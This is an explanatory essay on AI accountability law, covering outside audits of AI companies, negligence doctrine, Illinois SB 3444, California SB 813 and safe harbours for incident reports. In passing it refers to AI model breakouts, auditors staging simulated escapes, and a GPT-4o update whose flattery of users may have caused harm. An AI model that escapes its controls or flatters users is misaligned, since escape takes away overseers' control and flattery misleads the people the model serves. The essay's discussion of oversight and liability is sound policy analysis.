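Outside auditors could help if they can test a company's controls as well as read its policies. An auditor could stage a simulated escape to see whether the on-call staff stop it, or check whether an earlier fix still works. Confirming only that the company has a policy and that employees follow it won't show whether the policy works.

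The auditors are due a month before the standards. Until the standards are ready, an auditor might have little to measure a company against except the company's own rules. The companies will also hire the auditors, which creates the same difficulty as OpenAI's power to decide whether to invite its outside reviewers back.

The commitments don't close the gap in incident reporting either. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout. An auditor may discover a breakout that the company missed, but unless the auditor has a duty to tell someone else, the company could again decide when the public finds out.

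## Whether following a procedure protects a company in court

An AI company that has passed an outside audit or followed its own safety framework will want to say so if it is sued. Under ordinary American law, that evidence helps the company but rarely ends the case. Recent bills in Illinois and California would have given it much more weight.

### What a negligence claim has to prove

Most lawsuits over accidental harm are negligence claims. The person suing has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, and that the breach harmed them.

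The imaginary travel insurer's customer, who has a $40,000 hospital bill, could easily prove harm. The insurer could show that its engineer ran every required test, but this evidence bears mainly on whether the insurer breached its duty of care. A court could still find the testing inadequate if a reasonable insurer would have tested questions about medical exclusions.

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the federal judge Learned Hand proposed a way to think about reasonable care. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

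B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the exclusion questions would have cost the insurer $2,000 and prevented a 10% chance of a $40,000 loss. P × L is then $4,000, so leaving them out was negligent. If the chance was only 1%, P × L is $400 and it wasn't, although the customer has the same hospital bill. P is the chance as a sensible insurer would have estimated it beforehand. A jury that already knows about Lisbon may guess too high, as Fischhoff's students did.

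A claim can also fail on causation. Even if the engineer had skipped the tests, the customer would struggle to show that this caused the loss, because none of the 400 test questions covered exclusions. California's AB 316 (text on CalMatters) bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

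### The tugs without radios

The best-known American case on industry custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage, the Delaware Breakwater, in fair weather, and each lost a barge in the gale that followed. The government's weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The masters had brought their own sets aboard, and the tugs' owner did not check them.

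Most of the industry had not adopted radios either. Hand wrote that this was no final answer, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and "courts must in the end say what is required". A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the court held the tugs liable because with working sets they would have got the warning. (The barges were leaky too, so their owner shared the liability.)

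The court found no industry custom on radios, since one company supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. People therefore go a little too far when they cite the case as one in which a court condemned an entire industry's custom. *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case from Washington State, is a clearer example of that. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, and the court found the defendants negligent even though they had followed this standard practice. Courts usually defer to doctors more than this, but the broader principle has lasted. In 2013 a federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards don't determine whether someone was negligent.

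The tug case also shows how a court can guard against hindsight. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that afternoon, based on a milder forecast and before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. Hand remarked that courts seldom get such good evidence of what impartial experts thought at the time.

Someone suing over an AI system could look for similar evidence in rival companies' practices. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so a person harmed by the GPT-4o update might argue that OpenAI should have had one by April 2025. OpenAI could reply that a research test is less proven than a cheap radio. The person would also have to show that the model's flattery caused the harm, which may be harder.

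### When meeting a regulation is enough

American courts generally treat compliance with a regulation in much the same way. A company can tell the jury that it met the rule, but the jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. Regulations often set minimum standards, and the regulator may never have considered the danger in question. In the tugs' case, a federal statute on ships' radios required transmitters for calling for help, so the court found that the statute had no bearing on receivers for weather forecasts.

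Compliance can be a complete defence if a statute makes it one, or if federal law overrides state law (pre-emption). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart catheter burst inside a patient, and the US Supreme Court rejected his claims under state law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device, and Congress had barred states from adding different safety requirements for such devices. Congress had not set the same bar for drugs. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court upheld a verdict for a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, although the FDA had approved its warning label.

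The catheter's maker got its protection only after a demanding FDA review. The Supreme Court noted that the agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. Illinois considered giving AI developers similar protection without requiring any outside review.

### What Illinois's SB 3444 asked of developers

SB 3444 would have shielded developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms". The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer had to:

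- publish a safety protocol summarising its tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security practices;
- follow the protocol before releasing the model;
- publish a report at release, summarising the results and what it did about any risks;
- not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Nobody outside the company had to test whether the protocol worked. The developer had to explain how it judged its own safeguards and "whether and how" it would use third parties, so truthfully saying that it would not use them would apparently have been enough. It could also redact proprietary information.

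Under the bill, a developer with a similar protocol would also have counted as compliant if it agreed to the EU's safety requirements or to give a US agency access to its models for evaluation. The second route might have led to some real testing, but the protection depended on signing the agreement, regardless of what the agency found. The developer would also have been exempt from the publishing duties if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would be materially different from one it had already evaluated. It could therefore have skipped the tests entirely because of a reasonable but mistaken belief.

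The conditions on a developer's conduct mostly applied before release. A developer had to describe how it would monitor a released model, but if it then neglected the monitoring, it would apparently have kept its protection unless a court found it reckless. Because of the threshold for the size of the harm, victims could still have sued over an AI-assisted attack that killed eight people, but perhaps not over one that killed 100.

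Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. The company said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. A stronger argument for a shield is that jurors who know that 100 people died may find almost any precaution inadequate, whereas with a fixed procedure a developer at least knows beforehand what it has to do. One verdict could also bankrupt a company that had been careful.

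Negligence law already excuses a developer that took reasonable care. The bill's shield would help some careful developers that would otherwise lose because jurors make mistakes, but it would equally help careless developers, provided they weren't reckless. Nothing in the bill distinguished the two groups. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University added that for highly dangerous activities, a company's state of mind is typically irrelevant under the law.

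Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". By May, OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the liability shield. OpenAI said some people had taken its silence on that provision as an endorsement, according to a Transformer report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The bill never left committee, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records its last action on 22 May.

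Both companies backed the rival bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the law requires yearly independent audits. According to Miller's extract, the audits check whether a company complies with its own safety framework, however undemanding that framework is.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

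The first version of California's SB 813 offered broader legal protection but required more outside scrutiny. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. These bodies would have audited whether developers took "heightened care" and followed best practice, before and after release. They would also have had to plan for which updates would need a new certificate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), sharply criticises this version.

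Its analysts imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer only by proving intentional misconduct. The certifier might have lost its designation in response, but that would not have compensated the family.

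The analysts also thought the shield would discourage companies from examining certified products for dangers, because knowing about a danger could help to prove intent. Companies would have the same reason to avoid honest incident reviews, since they could lose their protection over a review written after a near miss if someone later got hurt.

The bill also provided weak oversight of the certifiers. They would have competed for customers, which would have given them a reason to lower their standards, and they would have audited their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

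A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, while independent experts could keep standards up to date. Certification was voluntary, so developers needed some reward for accepting it. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company could already point to its compliance with good standards in court. They argued that injured people should not lose their claims because a company had followed standards that turned out to be poor. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because terms like "heightened care" were vague.

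The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | What an injured person would need |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Proof of intent |
| Changes agreed by April 2025 | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took due care | Evidence that it didn't |
| Signed in September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Proof of negligence in the ordinary way |

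The final version of the bill, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the law roughly as the Consumer Attorneys had described it. It doesn't require developers to undergo audits. Companies may pay their auditors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The bill takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, though the state has until 2028 to publish its criteria for recognising auditors.

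Taken literally, the provision makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever the auditor found. A sensible court will want to know the result and whether the audit could have detected the fault that caused the harm. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could examine all of these carefully without measuring how often the product hurts anyone.

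Congress could still give companies much stronger protection. *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball describing a federal "liability standard" that protects developers from most liability as the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind.

### What lawyers take out of a review

Fear of lawsuits affects reviews long before a case reaches court, because a plaintiff can generally quote a company's own statements against it. The federal rules of evidence make a partial exception for repairs, so a plaintiff can't use a safeguard added after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. OpenAI could therefore add a sycophancy test, and plaintiffs couldn't use it to prove that the company should have had one earlier. But the exception doesn't cover an admission in the postmortem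 that the team knew enough to delay the release.

A cautious lawyer might therefore cut the paragraph about who decided what, while letting engineers describe the new safeguards at length. This may partly explain the gaps in OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face attack.

Companies can also put lawyers in charge of an investigation, which may keep what employees tell them confidential. Staff may then speak more freely, but the public gets a thinner version. The underlying facts don't become secret just because someone has told them to a lawyer, and a court can still order a company to hand over its original records. Litigation over the Tumbler Ridge shooting produced the order to release the killer's chat logs, which OpenAI had resisted. Lawsuits can make voluntary accounts more guarded and still bring out things that no voluntary account contained. (That order concerned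 secrecy, and did not decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.)

Aviation deals with this problem by keeping official conclusions about an accident's cause out of court. Federal law bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages. That report contains the board's conclusions and the probable cause. The board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports separately, and courts may admit those. A family suing Boeing could use the recorded movements of the stabiliser, but would have to prove fault without quoting the board's conclusions. Companies that join an investigation as parties can't have their lawyers represent them in it. By contrast, OpenAI's outside counsel took part in the company's response to the Hugging Face attack.

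These limits protect the findings of an independent public body. If a company's own postmortem had the same protection, the company could put its most damaging admissions there and keep them from a jury. Any such protection would need to leave the underlying messages, logs and test results available to the people suing.

### A safe harbour for candid reports

The reporting safe harbours that GovAI wants to pilot can be far narrower than SB 3444, which would have stopped injured people from recovering their losses. A reporting safe harbour could offer a company only a smaller fine for a violation it discloses promptly, or a promise that nobody may quote the report in a lawsuit. Injured people could still sue and prove their case from other evidence.

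Pilots already have a similar scheme, which lets them report mistakes confidentially to NASA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use these reports to punish pilots, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

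A safe harbour might have encouraged OpenAI to explain why its responders let the test continue on 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack, because a regulator could have promised not to use the explanation against the company.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a company could report only when it expected to be caught, gain the protection and change nothing. A short deadline would help with the first problem, and the regulator could withdraw the protection if the company failed to fix the fault. It is also uncertain how much fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. Companies also have trade secrets and reputations to protect, and a safe harbour would do little to prevent embarrassment. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with a pilot, which could show whether companies report more incidents and whether their reports explain the decisions people made.

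A pilot programme modelled on the aviation scheme would cover near misses and exclude incidents that caused damage. OpenAI could have used it to report the scanning on 27 June, but not the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later.
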